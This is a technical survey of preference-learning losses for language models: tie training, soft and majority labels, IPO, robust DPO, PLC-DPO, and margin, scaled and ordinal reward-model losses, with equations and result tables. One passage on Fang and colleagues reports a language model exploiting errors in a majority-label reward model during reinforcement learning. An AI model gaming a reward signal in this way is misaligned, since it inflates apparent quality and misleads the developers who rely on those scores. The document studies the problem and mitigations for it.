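In a simplified model that adds up weighted features, DPO provably gives spurious features some weight even with unlimited data. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) summarizes the two mechanisms behind this. Chosen responses may have more of the feature on average; for example, they may tend to be longer. The feature may also vary with real quality from pair to pair, so DPO gives it some of the weight that should go to quality.

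Tie training adds pairs whose responses are equally good but differ in spurious features. Each response wins half the time, either because the label is random or because the pair appears once in each direction. The training loss stays the same. If the model favors one response in a tie by a margin m, the average loss over the two labels is

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

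When two responses are equally good and either label is equally likely, the expected loss is lowest when the model's margin between them, m, is 0. Suppose a model prefers the longer response by a margin of 2. If the label favors the longer response, training increases the margin with a strength of 0.12. If it favors the shorter one, training reduces the margin with a strength of 0.88. On average, training shrinks the preference for length until it is gone. A preference for real quality is unaffected, because the two responses don't differ in quality.

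In the main language-model experiment, a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as the street number, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in the training data. The researchers then tested the model on data without that correlation and on data where it was reversed.

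| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties that differ little in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties that differ a lot in irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The improvement from training with ties probably doesn't come from the extra data they added. Both types of tie added the same amount, but one helped much more than the other. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, increasing the number of ordinary pairs from 2,000 to 128,000 left accuracy on reversed data at about 25 percent.

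A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), examined which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the model already gives it a margin of 0. Some ties increase reliance on spurious features, because reducing the weight on one feature can shift weight to others. Training on the ordinary pairs first, then adding the ties with the largest margins in either direction, worked well. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on reversed hotel data was 92.1 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ties. In a second task, the researchers inserted emojis into responses from PKU-SafeRLHF so that the number of emojis predicted which response was safe. Accuracy was 68.4 percent with the selected ties and 59.3 percent with random ones.

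### Conditions and objections

Tie training works only if the tied responses are about equally good, because a false tie teaches the model to ignore a real difference. The tied responses must also differ in the features that the developer wants the model to ignore, and the dataset still needs ordinary pairs to show which qualities are good. The proofs make further assumptions, including that training changes the model's weights only slightly. The language-model experiments used a small model and artificial correlations, so the benefit for natural preference data is unproven.

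Tie training just edits the dataset until the unwanted correlation is weaker, but the developer doesn't have to identify the spurious features first. A varied set of ties can weaken several such correlations at once, including ones nobody has noticed.

A more serious objection is that the method needs a judge who can recognize equal quality. If a judge mistakes confident writing for correct writing, the responses that judge marks as tied will sound equally confident but may not be equally correct. Moya and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. If a more careful judge selects the ties, their method can reduce reliance on features that fool a quick judge, but it can't correct the careful judge's own errors.

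Someone with a careful judge might instead ask which response in each close pair is slightly better and train on the answers. This takes more work and is risky, because irrelevant features are most likely to sway a judge when the real difference is tiny. The same risk applies to close pairs in existing datasets. Their labels may be worse than random, which is a reason to drop these pairs or balance their labels.

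The pairs scored zero in HelpSteer3-Preference are an obvious source of ties, but they need checking because split votes don't always mean that the two responses are equally good. "Both are bad" votes in Chatbot Arena are a poor source of ties because they don't always mean equal quality either.

Developers can also label ties to counteract a known bias instead of labeling them at random. *Style-Debiased DPO* describes a method that always labels the response in the less favored style as the winner, and weights these ties to cancel the average style difference in the ordinary pairs. Unlike balanced labels, these labels can overcorrect and make a model averse to the favored style if they are used too heavily. HelpSteer3-Preference may already contain a mild version of such labels, because its rule favors the shorter of two tied responses.

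## How binary and soft labels act in the training loss

After filtering, each remaining pair's label determines how far apart the loss pushes the scores of the two responses. A pair with a preference probability (p) of 0.55 can end up with a small, stable margin or one that keeps growing throughout training, depending on how the developer turned votes into a label and which loss they chose.

### Target margins

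Let t be the label, the probability it assigns to the first response, and let m be the model's margin for that response over the other. The logistic loss, which reward models and DPO share, is

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -\,t\log\sigma(m) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-m)$$

A binary label has a t of 1 or 0, which removes one of the two terms. The slope of the loss is σ(m) − t, so the loss is lowest when the model's own probability, σ(m), equals the label. Solving for m gives the target margin, which Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, also derive for DPO:

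$$m^* = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The target margin is 0.2 for a label of 0.55 and 2.94 for a label of 0.95. A label of 1 has no finite target, because σ(m) never reaches 1. The loss for that label is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, and widening the margin always lowers it a little more.

In DPO, the margin is β times a change in log probabilities, so these targets correspond to very different changes in probability. With a β of 0.1, a margin of 0.2 means that the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is about 7 times what it was under the reference model. With a margin of 2.94, the ratio is about 6 trillion times what it was.

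Margins on binary labels stay finite in practice because training ends and one model has to fit thousands of pairs. A pair's margin is therefore determined by the length of training and the other pairs, rather than by anything the raters said about that pair.

### A random vote or the majority

Suppose a dataset records the vote of one randomly drawn rater. The vote is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is

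$$-\,p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the loss for a soft label of p. Across many similar pairs where p is 0.55, the 45 percent of votes for the less popular response keep the margin from growing past 0.2. If a pair has several votes, training on each vote separately has the same effect as training on the vote share.

A majority label removes this counterweight. If the whole pool voted, every pair with a p of 0.55 would get a label of 1. Small panels exaggerate less, because they sometimes pick the less popular response:

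| p | Target margin, one random vote | Target margin, majority of three | Target margin, majority of the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 | none |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.69 | none |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 4.92 | none |

Adding raters therefore makes majority labels more accurate about which response is more popular and less accurate about how popular it is.

A random vote gives the right loss only on average. A model large enough to memorize individual pairs can fit each vote as a label of 0 or 1, so the votes on similar pairs no longer average out. Soft labels avoid this problem if the estimates of p are good, but an estimate based on the share of three votes is often 0 or 1 too.

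### Gradient weights for a close pair

Several variants of DPO handle close pairs differently, as their gradient weights show. A pair's weight is how strongly it pushes the margin up at a given point in training, and a negative weight pushes the margin down. In the table, $\hat p$ is the soft label for the preferred response, so it is at least 0.5.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Gradient weight |
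|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | $1-\sigma(m)$ |
| Conservative DPO | $-\hat p\log\sigma(m)-(1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-m)$ | $\hat p-\sigma(m)$ |
| Geometric DPO | $-\log\sigma((2\hat p-1)m)$ | $(2\hat p-1)\,[1-\sigma((2\hat p-1)m)]$ |
| IPO | $\left(\frac{m}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | $(1-2m)/\beta^2$ |

Conservative DPO is the logistic loss with a soft label. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* introduces geometric DPO, which replaces the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, and does the same for the loser with the weights reversed. With a label of 0.55, the winner's average gives the first response a weight of 0.55 and the second a weight of 0.45. The two averages are then nearly the same, so the margin is multiplied by only 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 0.1.

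Training starts with a margin of 0, where the model gives each response a probability of 0.5. Later, the model might give the preferred response a probability of 0.9, a margin of 2.2. The weights at these two points are:

| Method and label | Weight at the start | Weight at a model probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, any pair | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conservative DPO, 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| Geometric DPO, 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
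| Conservative DPO, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Geometric DPO, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

For any given label, conservative and geometric DPO start with the same weight on a pair, but the weights diverge as the margin grows. In conservative DPO, the label is a target, so training on the pair reduces the margin once the model is more confident than the label. Geometric DPO instead uses the label to set how much the pair matters. A label of 0.55 gives a small weight, but that weight is always positive, so the margin has no finite target even for a close pair.

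For an exact tie, with a label of 0.5, conservative DPO pulls any margin back to 0, while geometric DPO ignores the pair. The paper considers conservative DPO's updates unnecessary and counts avoiding them as an advantage of geometric DPO. But tie training depends on those updates to weaken a preference for length or flattery, so it wouldn't work with geometric DPO.

IPO's weight is on a different scale, so only its changes can be compared. It falls to zero at a margin of 0.5, where the model's probability is 0.62. At a probability of 0.9, the weight is 3.4 times its starting size and acts to reduce the margin, even if every rater preferred the chosen response.

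### IPO's argument against the logistic loss

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They argue that the logistic loss works badly when preferences are certain or nearly certain. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO in effect maximizes the average log odds that people prefer the model's responses, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On the log-odds scale, raising a preference probability from 0.95 to 0.99 counts as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.84.

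When the probability that one response is preferred is 1, the log odds are infinite and outweigh any finite penalty, so the best language model under this objective never produces the rejected response, whatever the value of β. Datasets often record preferences as certain even when people are rarely unanimous. If 80 percent of people prefer one response, a single vote favors it 80 percent of the time, and three votes favor it unanimously 51 percent of the time. In each case, DPO receives the same label as it would if everyone preferred that response.

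RLHF, which trains a reward model first, is partly protected against this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that reward models usually underfit binary labels, so their scores stay finite and the penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

IPO maximizes the preference probability itself instead of its log odds. For a pair considered alone, the target margin is p − 0.5, which is 0.05 when p is 0.55, 0.45 when p is 0.95 and only 0.5 when p is 1. As with DPO, a random vote gives the right loss on average.

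In an example with two possible responses, the reference model produces each half the time and everybody prefers the first. DPO learns to produce the first response every time. IPO produces it with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 51 percent when β is 10 and 99 percent when β is 0.1, so β controls how far the model moves from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training on three possible responses with one vote for each pair. DPO converged on the top response at every β, while IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large.

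These experiments involved no language models. They show that DPO's penalty can fail in principle, but a real training run may stop long before the margins become extreme. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* did train language models with a loss it calls IPO, but its formula applies β twice. With a β of 0.1, the target for the change in log probabilities is 50 instead of 5, so those results don't test the original method.

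### Experiments with soft labels in DPO

The 2024 paper that introduced geometric DPO tested it against ordinary and conservative DPO. PaLM 2-L provided the soft labels, and the model being trained was the smaller PaLM 2-XS. The data covered summaries, chats and plans for everyday tasks. Two modified versions of the planning data had even more middling labels. "Skewed" left out labels of 0.8 and above, and "Stairs" had more pairs at lower confidence levels. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer to one from PaLM 2-L or GPT-4.

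| Data | DPO vs PaLM 2-L | Conservative vs PaLM 2-L | Geometric vs PaLM 2-L | DPO vs GPT-4 | Conservative vs GPT-4 | Geometric vs GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful chats | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless chats | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
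| Plans, Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plans, Stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

Geometric DPO did best in every column, and the paper reports that geometric averaging produced larger average gains on the planning data, where middling labels are common. Against GPT-4's answers, the average gain was 6.7 to 8.4 points on the planning data and 0.8 to 4.6 points on the other data.

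But those averages include the comparison with conservative methods, and conservative DPO did very poorly on plans. Against PaLM 2-L, geometric DPO's gain over ordinary DPO was no larger on plans (1.5 to 2.3 points) than on the other data (2.3 to 2.7 points). Its gain was larger on plans only against GPT-4. It is therefore clearer that conservative DPO does poorly on plans than that geometric DPO especially helps with middling labels.

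The method with the most accurate targets did worst, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing good responses. Conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the judge preferred, averaged over three sets of pairs. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0 percent on familiar pairs to 61.6 percent on pairs that included GPT-4's responses. But the models wrote their test answers by choosing the most probable next word at each step. If the reference model gives a mediocre answer a much higher probability than a better one, a modest margin can leave the mediocre answer more probable.

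The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 100 possible actions, in which many training examples came from a low-reward region. Conservative DPO kept its peak there, while the other two methods moved to higher rewards. Conservative DPO arguably followed the RLHF objective, which balances reward against staying close to the starting distribution. A smaller β would weaken the pull toward that distribution. The paper found that geometric DPO worked best with a β of 0.3 and ordinary DPO with 0.1, but its plot of results for different β values leaves out conservative DPO.

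The test also favored methods that strongly follow the judge's preferences. PaLM 2-L supplied the labels, judged the results and generated one response in every training pair. DPO's binary labels recorded which response PaLM 2-L favored, so they worked like majority labels. If PaLM 2-L gave one plan a preference probability of 0.6, a model that always wrote that kind of plan would win under the same judge, even if many people disliked it. The results therefore don't show which method people would prefer.

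Conservative DPO also did poorly in a later test with a different judge. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) used a reward model to compare responses from three language models trained on UltraFeedback, and conservative DPO lost to ordinary DPO in 18 of 21 comparisons. Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which makes labels less certain without evidence about each pair, so this result is only indirect evidence about soft labels from votes.

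### Reward margins on diverging pairs

Reward models are simpler to test, because a developer can check whether their margins are smaller on pairs that people disagree on. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it favored.

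| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Agreed tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging preference | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about pairs on which annotators agreed. Training on all labels lowered confidence everywhere but didn't separate the two groups. On HelpSteer2, confidence was somewhat lower for diverging pairs with either kind of label. Confidence was also lower for ties on both datasets, so it did reflect indifference in some cases.

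Training on all labels did correct the model's average overconfidence. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it favored an average probability of 0.762, but matched individual annotators' choices only 66.3 percent of the time. For the model trained on all labels, the figures were 0.647 and 64.8 percent, so its average confidence was about right, even though it couldn't distinguish the pairs that warranted lower confidence.

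The Bradley–Terry model doesn't by itself explain that failure. If three of four annotators prefer one response, p is probably lower than if all four do, and the model can represent this with a smaller margin between the two responses' scores. The reward models may not have learned the difference because they had only about 10,000 pairs, or because the signs of a divisive response are subtle. They were right only about two thirds of the time, so their ability to estimate p for any pair was limited.

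### Soft and majority labels compared

Fang and colleagues compared soft and majority labels in May 2026, using Llama models of three sizes. They counted each tie as half a vote for each side and dropped pairs with an even split. With MultiPref's four annotators, the lowest remaining soft label was therefore 0.625, so the test leaves out the pairs where the choice of label might matter most.

The table shows results on RewardBench. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded choice. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

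| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, soft | Brier score, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
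| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |

Soft labels gave higher accuracy in four of the seven cases and majority labels in three. The largest gap favored majority labels, but it was for the smallest model on MultiPref, where the soft-label model did worse than guessing. Both 8B comparisons favored soft labels. Perhaps small models benefit from the stronger push of a binary label, although the 1B model trained on HelpSteer3 did better with soft labels.

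The evidence that soft labels give better probabilities is stronger. They gave the lower Brier score in five of the seven cases. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, they were better in five cases and practically equal in one, but majority labels did better for the 8B model trained on HelpSteer2 (0.235 against 0.248). Fang and colleagues report these figures without margins of error, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

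They then used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to train a language model with reinforcement learning, and scored the results with a separate, stronger reward model. With the majority-label reward model, these scores soon deteriorated, a sign that the language model was exploiting errors in the reward model. The scores held up better with the soft-label model. When they used the reward models only to pick the best of several finished responses, the choice of label made little difference. Exaggerated margins may do more harm when a language model is repeatedly updated to increase its reward.

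### What a modeled variance adds

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on soft labels can't distinguish indifference from firm disagreement among people, even if the labels are perfect, because a label of 0.5 sets a target margin of 0 in both cases.

A Gaussian reward model can record the difference in each response's standard deviation, s, as long as it also learns from Fang and colleagues' two threshold labels, which they call anchors. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the low and high thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the normal scores that correspond to how often the response passes each one. The standard deviation and the average reward, r, are then

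$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

In an invented example, the thresholds are −1 and 1. A plain answer passes the low threshold 84 percent of the time and the high one 16 percent, so z₁ is 1, z₂ is −1, s is 1 and r is 0. A provocative answer passes them 69 and 31 percent of the time, so s is 2 and r is still 0. People are equally likely to prefer either answer, but more of them find the provocative one very good or very bad.

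A developer can use s to avoid divisive responses, for instance by ranking them by r − s instead of r. The plain answer then scores −1 and the provocative one −2. Fang and colleagues found that this kind of cautious ranking selected responses that their stronger reward model scored higher.

With anchors, the 3B model trained on MultiPref scored 78.4 to 82.1 percent on RewardBench, compared with 71.7 percent for ordinary soft labels. But the anchors came from another reward model and from AI judges that scored 81.7 to 93.1 percent on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may come from those models' quality judgments rather than from modeling variance. A Gaussian model without anchors scored 73.2 percent, about the same as an ordinary one.

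Zhang and colleagues obtained the extra information from annotators by training a similar model on their ties and their slight and significant preferences. They measured how well it ranked diverging pairs above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, while ordinary reward models scored between 0.438 and 0.489. It predicted preferences about as accurately as they did. The variance helped identify some diverging pairs, but a score near 0.6 is too low to filter pairs reliably.

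### Correcting for wrong labels

Some methods assume that a minority vote is a mistake and try to undo it. Robust DPO does this with a known flip rate ε, the share of labels that point the wrong way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l)-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

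The first term is the loss for the recorded label, and the second subtracts the loss for the opposite label. The gradient weight is (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) − σ(m). With a flip rate ε of 0.2, a pair starts with a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The larger weight on correct labels compensates for the wrong ones, so the average weight equals the weight DPO would have on clean labels. When ε is 0.5, the labels are pure noise, the denominator is 0 and no correction is possible.

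The correction is right only if the minority votes really are errors. Suppose a dataset has many similar pairs with one vote each, and 80 percent of the votes favor the same kind of response. The three losses have these target margins:

| Loss | Target margin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1.39 |
| Conservative DPO with 20% label smoothing | 0.75 |
| Robust DPO with a flip rate of 20% | none |

When 20 percent of votes go against the majority, the votes alone don't show whether the cause is real disagreement or labeling error. If 20 percent of people truly prefer the other kind of response, ordinary DPO has the right target, and robust DPO wrongly treats their preference as error. If everyone has the same preference and 20 percent of the labels are clerical errors, robust DPO has the right target. Adding label smoothing to single votes moves the target too far toward 50 percent in either case,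 because the votes already reflect the disagreement.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that flip rates of 5 to 20 percent cover most real annotation noise. A developer can't simply infer the rate from how often labelers disagree, because some disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than errors.

Qu and colleagues let the correction vary from pair to pair. They show that giving different weights to the two possible labels shifts the target margin by the logarithm of the ratio of the weights. If p is 0.95 and 20 percent of labels are flipped, 77 percent of labels favor the first response and the target falls from 2.94 to 1.21. Weighting labels for the first response 5.7 times as heavily as labels for the second restores the target to 2.94.

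The right ratio is unknown in practice, so a small network learns the weights. It is trained to keep the language model's preferences the same when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. This requires no clean labels, and Qu and colleagues report larger improvements at medium and high flip rates. But consistency is only indirect evidence of correctness, since a model that always prefers the longer response would also be consistent after translation.

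After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, PLC-DPO compares the model's own margin for each pair with a running average and divides the pair's weight among three possibilities. "Clean" keeps the label, "flip" reverses it, and "tie" pushes the margin towards 0. When no possibility stands out, the method stays close to ordinary DPO.

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. Its responses beat those of ordinary DPO 60.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 55.5 percent for the next-best method. In its worst case, PLC-DPO won 41.2 percent of the time. A reward model judged these comparisons. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, PLC-DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO was 56.75 percent on 200 prompts and 61.25 percent on another 80.

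Most of the benefit seems to come from reversing labels rather than recognizing ties. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average win rate on four benchmarks was 59.0 percent for the full method, 57.6 percent without the option to recognize ties and 51.6 percent without the option to reverse labels. Recognizing ties may matter more when they are common. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30 percent of the training pairs with pairs that had equal scores, the win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3 to 68.5 percent.

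The flip option is also the riskiest part, because training on flipped labels can reinforce the model's mistakes. PLC-DPO measures each margin relative to the average, so a correct label with a positive but below-average margin counts as evidence for a flip. When Cho and colleagues reversed 5 percent of labels, the method gave 26.5 percent of its weight to flips. Some of the original labels were surely wrong too, but the method may also have been reversing correct labels on close pairs.

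Human votes in MultiPref provide a limited check on the tie option. The method gave this option an average weight of 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for diverging pairs and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called a tie. The weights rise in the expected order, but the differences are small. Even when most annotators saw a tie, the method gave about 90 percent of the weight to keeping or reversing the label.

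## Training losses that use preference strength or ties

PLC-DPO has to infer which pairs are close from a model's own margins. If raters answered "slightly better", "much better" or "tie", a loss can use those answers directly. Strength ratings can set how far apart two scores should be or how much weight a pair gets, and declared ties can be used to bring two scores closer.

### Margin, scaled and regression losses

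Let Δ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and let k be the reported strength: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss, which Meta introduced with Llama 2, subtracts k inside the logistic function. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference, multiplies the ordinary loss by k:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta-k), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -k\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

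Regression doesn't compare responses at all. The model learns to predict the rating z that annotators gave to a single response, by minimizing the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \big(r_\phi(x,y)-z\big)^2$$

The margin loss assumes that each step on the strength scale corresponds to the same difference in score. A "much better" pair with a score difference of 3 has the same loss as a "slightly better" pair with a difference of 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, differences of 1, 2 and 3 correspond to preference probabilities of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, but the words "slightly" and "much" don't imply those values. The loss keeps falling after the score difference Δ passes the margin k, so the margin isn't a target.

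The scaled loss counts a "much better" label three times as much as a "slightly better" one, as if the pair appeared three times in the data. This requires no assumption about the distances between scores. Regression treats a point as worth the same everywhere on the rating scale, so the difference between 4 and 3 equals the difference between 1 and 0.

Both strength losses change what the model learns when votes conflict. Suppose a dataset has many similar pairs, with one vote each:

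| Votes | Target, ordinary loss | Target, margin loss | Target, scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% "slightly better" for A, 25% "slightly better" for B | 1.10 | 1.78 | 1.10 |
| 50% "much better" for A, 50% "slightly better" for B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

In the second row, raters are evenly split, but both strength losses train the model to score A as clearly better. A developer may want that, since A's supporters care more, but the model's scores no longer estimate p, the share of raters who prefer A.

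### The comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference

HelpSteer2-Preference allowed a fair comparison of these losses because the same annotators rated and compared the same responses. In October 2024, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark that reward models have since saturated.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
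|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | – |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little as long as the loss uses preference strength. The scores support the first part of that conclusion better than the part about strength. The margin loss also uses strength, but from the ordinary starting point it did no better overall than the plain loss, gaining 4.1 points on safety questions and losing 3.1 on reasoning. With 2,985 test questions, the sampling error on one score is at least half a point, so the 1.2-point gap between the scaled and plain losses is only modest evidence that scaling helps.

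The second column suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. Training on ratings and then comparisons gave a better model than training on either alone, but only with the scaled loss. Training with the plain or margin loss didn't improve on the initial regression model.

Regression scores are also easier to interpret. They stay near the 0-to-4 range of the ratings, so a 4 means "perfectly helpful" for any prompt. Wang and colleagues' best Bradley–Terry model gave scores between −33.50 and 2.65, which are meaningful only when comparing responses to the same prompt.

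The losses made almost no difference when Wang and colleagues adapted them to DPO. Length-controlled win rates were 40.4 percent for plain DPO, 41.1 for margin DPO and 41.0 for scaled DPO, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. The margins may have had so little effect because margin DPO used a small penalty weight, β, of 0.001. At that value, meeting a margin of 1 would take a change of 1,000 in log probability. If changes during training stay far below that, the three preference strengths act as nearly equal weights of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95.

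### Learning the distances from the labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose the margins and weights by hand, with no model of how people assign the labels. They propose ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories. It learns a series of thresholds along the score difference, and each label covers the interval between two of them. If $\zeta_k$ is the threshold where label k begins, the probability of that label is

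$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta)$$

and the loss is −log P(k) for the label the annotators gave. Suppose training finds thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", with the same values in the other direction. For a score difference of 2, the model predicts "much better" with probability 12 percent, "better" 50 percent, "slightly better" 20 percent, a tie 11 percent and a preference for the other response 8 percent. In this invented case, "better" covers an interval 2.5 times as wide as "slightly better", which a fixed margin of 1 per step couldn't represent.

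Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds to keep the thresholds and scores from growing without limit. Without it, if the model puts every training pair in the right interval, scaling up all scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss.

They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each resulting reward model on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, for 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Each average below covers the six reward models trained with a given loss.

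| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Combinations won, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% | 1 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 62.0% | 2 |
| Soft labels assigned by strength | 73.8% | 59.9% | 1 |
| Ordinal, same thresholds in both directions | 78.5% | 63.8% | 7 |
| Ordinal, separate thresholds for each direction | 75.1% | 60.1% | 0 |
| Ordinal, penalty at every threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% | 1 |

The symmetric ordinal loss did best on average, but by only 1 to 2 points over the best simpler loss, and a simpler loss did better in a third of the combinations. The soft labels in this test are a fixed probability for each strength level, so their poor result isn't evidence against soft labels from votes.

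The ordinal model also predicts preference strength, but with limited success. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, it gave the exact label 29.7 percent of the time and came within one level 72.5 percent of the time, though the paper's introduction gives about 85 percent for predictions within one level. If those pairs have the same distribution of labels as HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, always predicting zero would be exactly right about 22 percent of the time and within one level about 55 percent.

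Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models and got much worse results, between 37 and 49 percent within one level. They conclude that the model must learn scores and thresholds together. But a constant guess would have done better, which suggests that their method of fitting the thresholds was poor. A better method might close some of the gap.

The paper reports that when the models preferred the wrong response on RewardBench, the ordinal model's average margin was 87 percent smaller than that of a plain Bradley–Terry model (0.50 versus 3.83). This comparison is hard to interpret because the two losses put scores on different scales. The penalty on thresholds may also shrink the ordinal model's margins on correct answers. The number of errors, which fell from 433 to 282, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

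Learned thresholds protect against one kind of inconsistency. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one level, performance barely changed, even with every label affected, because the thresholds could shift too. If the two vendors for a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference used the same words differently, one set of thresholds couldn't fit both, but a developer could learn a set for each.

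### Comparing preferences with each other

Another way to avoid fixed distances is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use the answer to set a margin. If a judge prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the model's current score difference between C and D becomes the margin for A and B:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\Delta_{AB}-\Delta_{CD}\big)$$

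Training treats $\Delta_{CD}$ as a fixed number because otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to prefer D to C. To keep training stable, the researchers also limit the margin to between 0 and a chosen maximum, and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model.

They tested the method with DPO on Llama-3.2-3B. In one experiment, they derived the comparisons from UltraFeedback's score gaps. In the other, they used only 5,000 pairs and had GPT-4.1 compare the preferences. They used UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, to measure how often each model's responses beat those of ordinary DPO.

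| Loss | Win rate, comparisons from score gaps | Win rate, comparisons by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Margin equal to the score gap | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Loss scaled by the score gap | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Margin from comparing preferences | 62.4% | 62.2% |

The margin loss clearly beat the scaled loss here, the reverse of the reward-model results on HelpSteer2-Preference. This may be partly because the tests measure different things. Models trained with the two losses were almost equally accurate at predicting which response was labeled as preferred in UltraFeedback (71.9 and 72.1 percent), and differed only in the quality of the responses they wrote.

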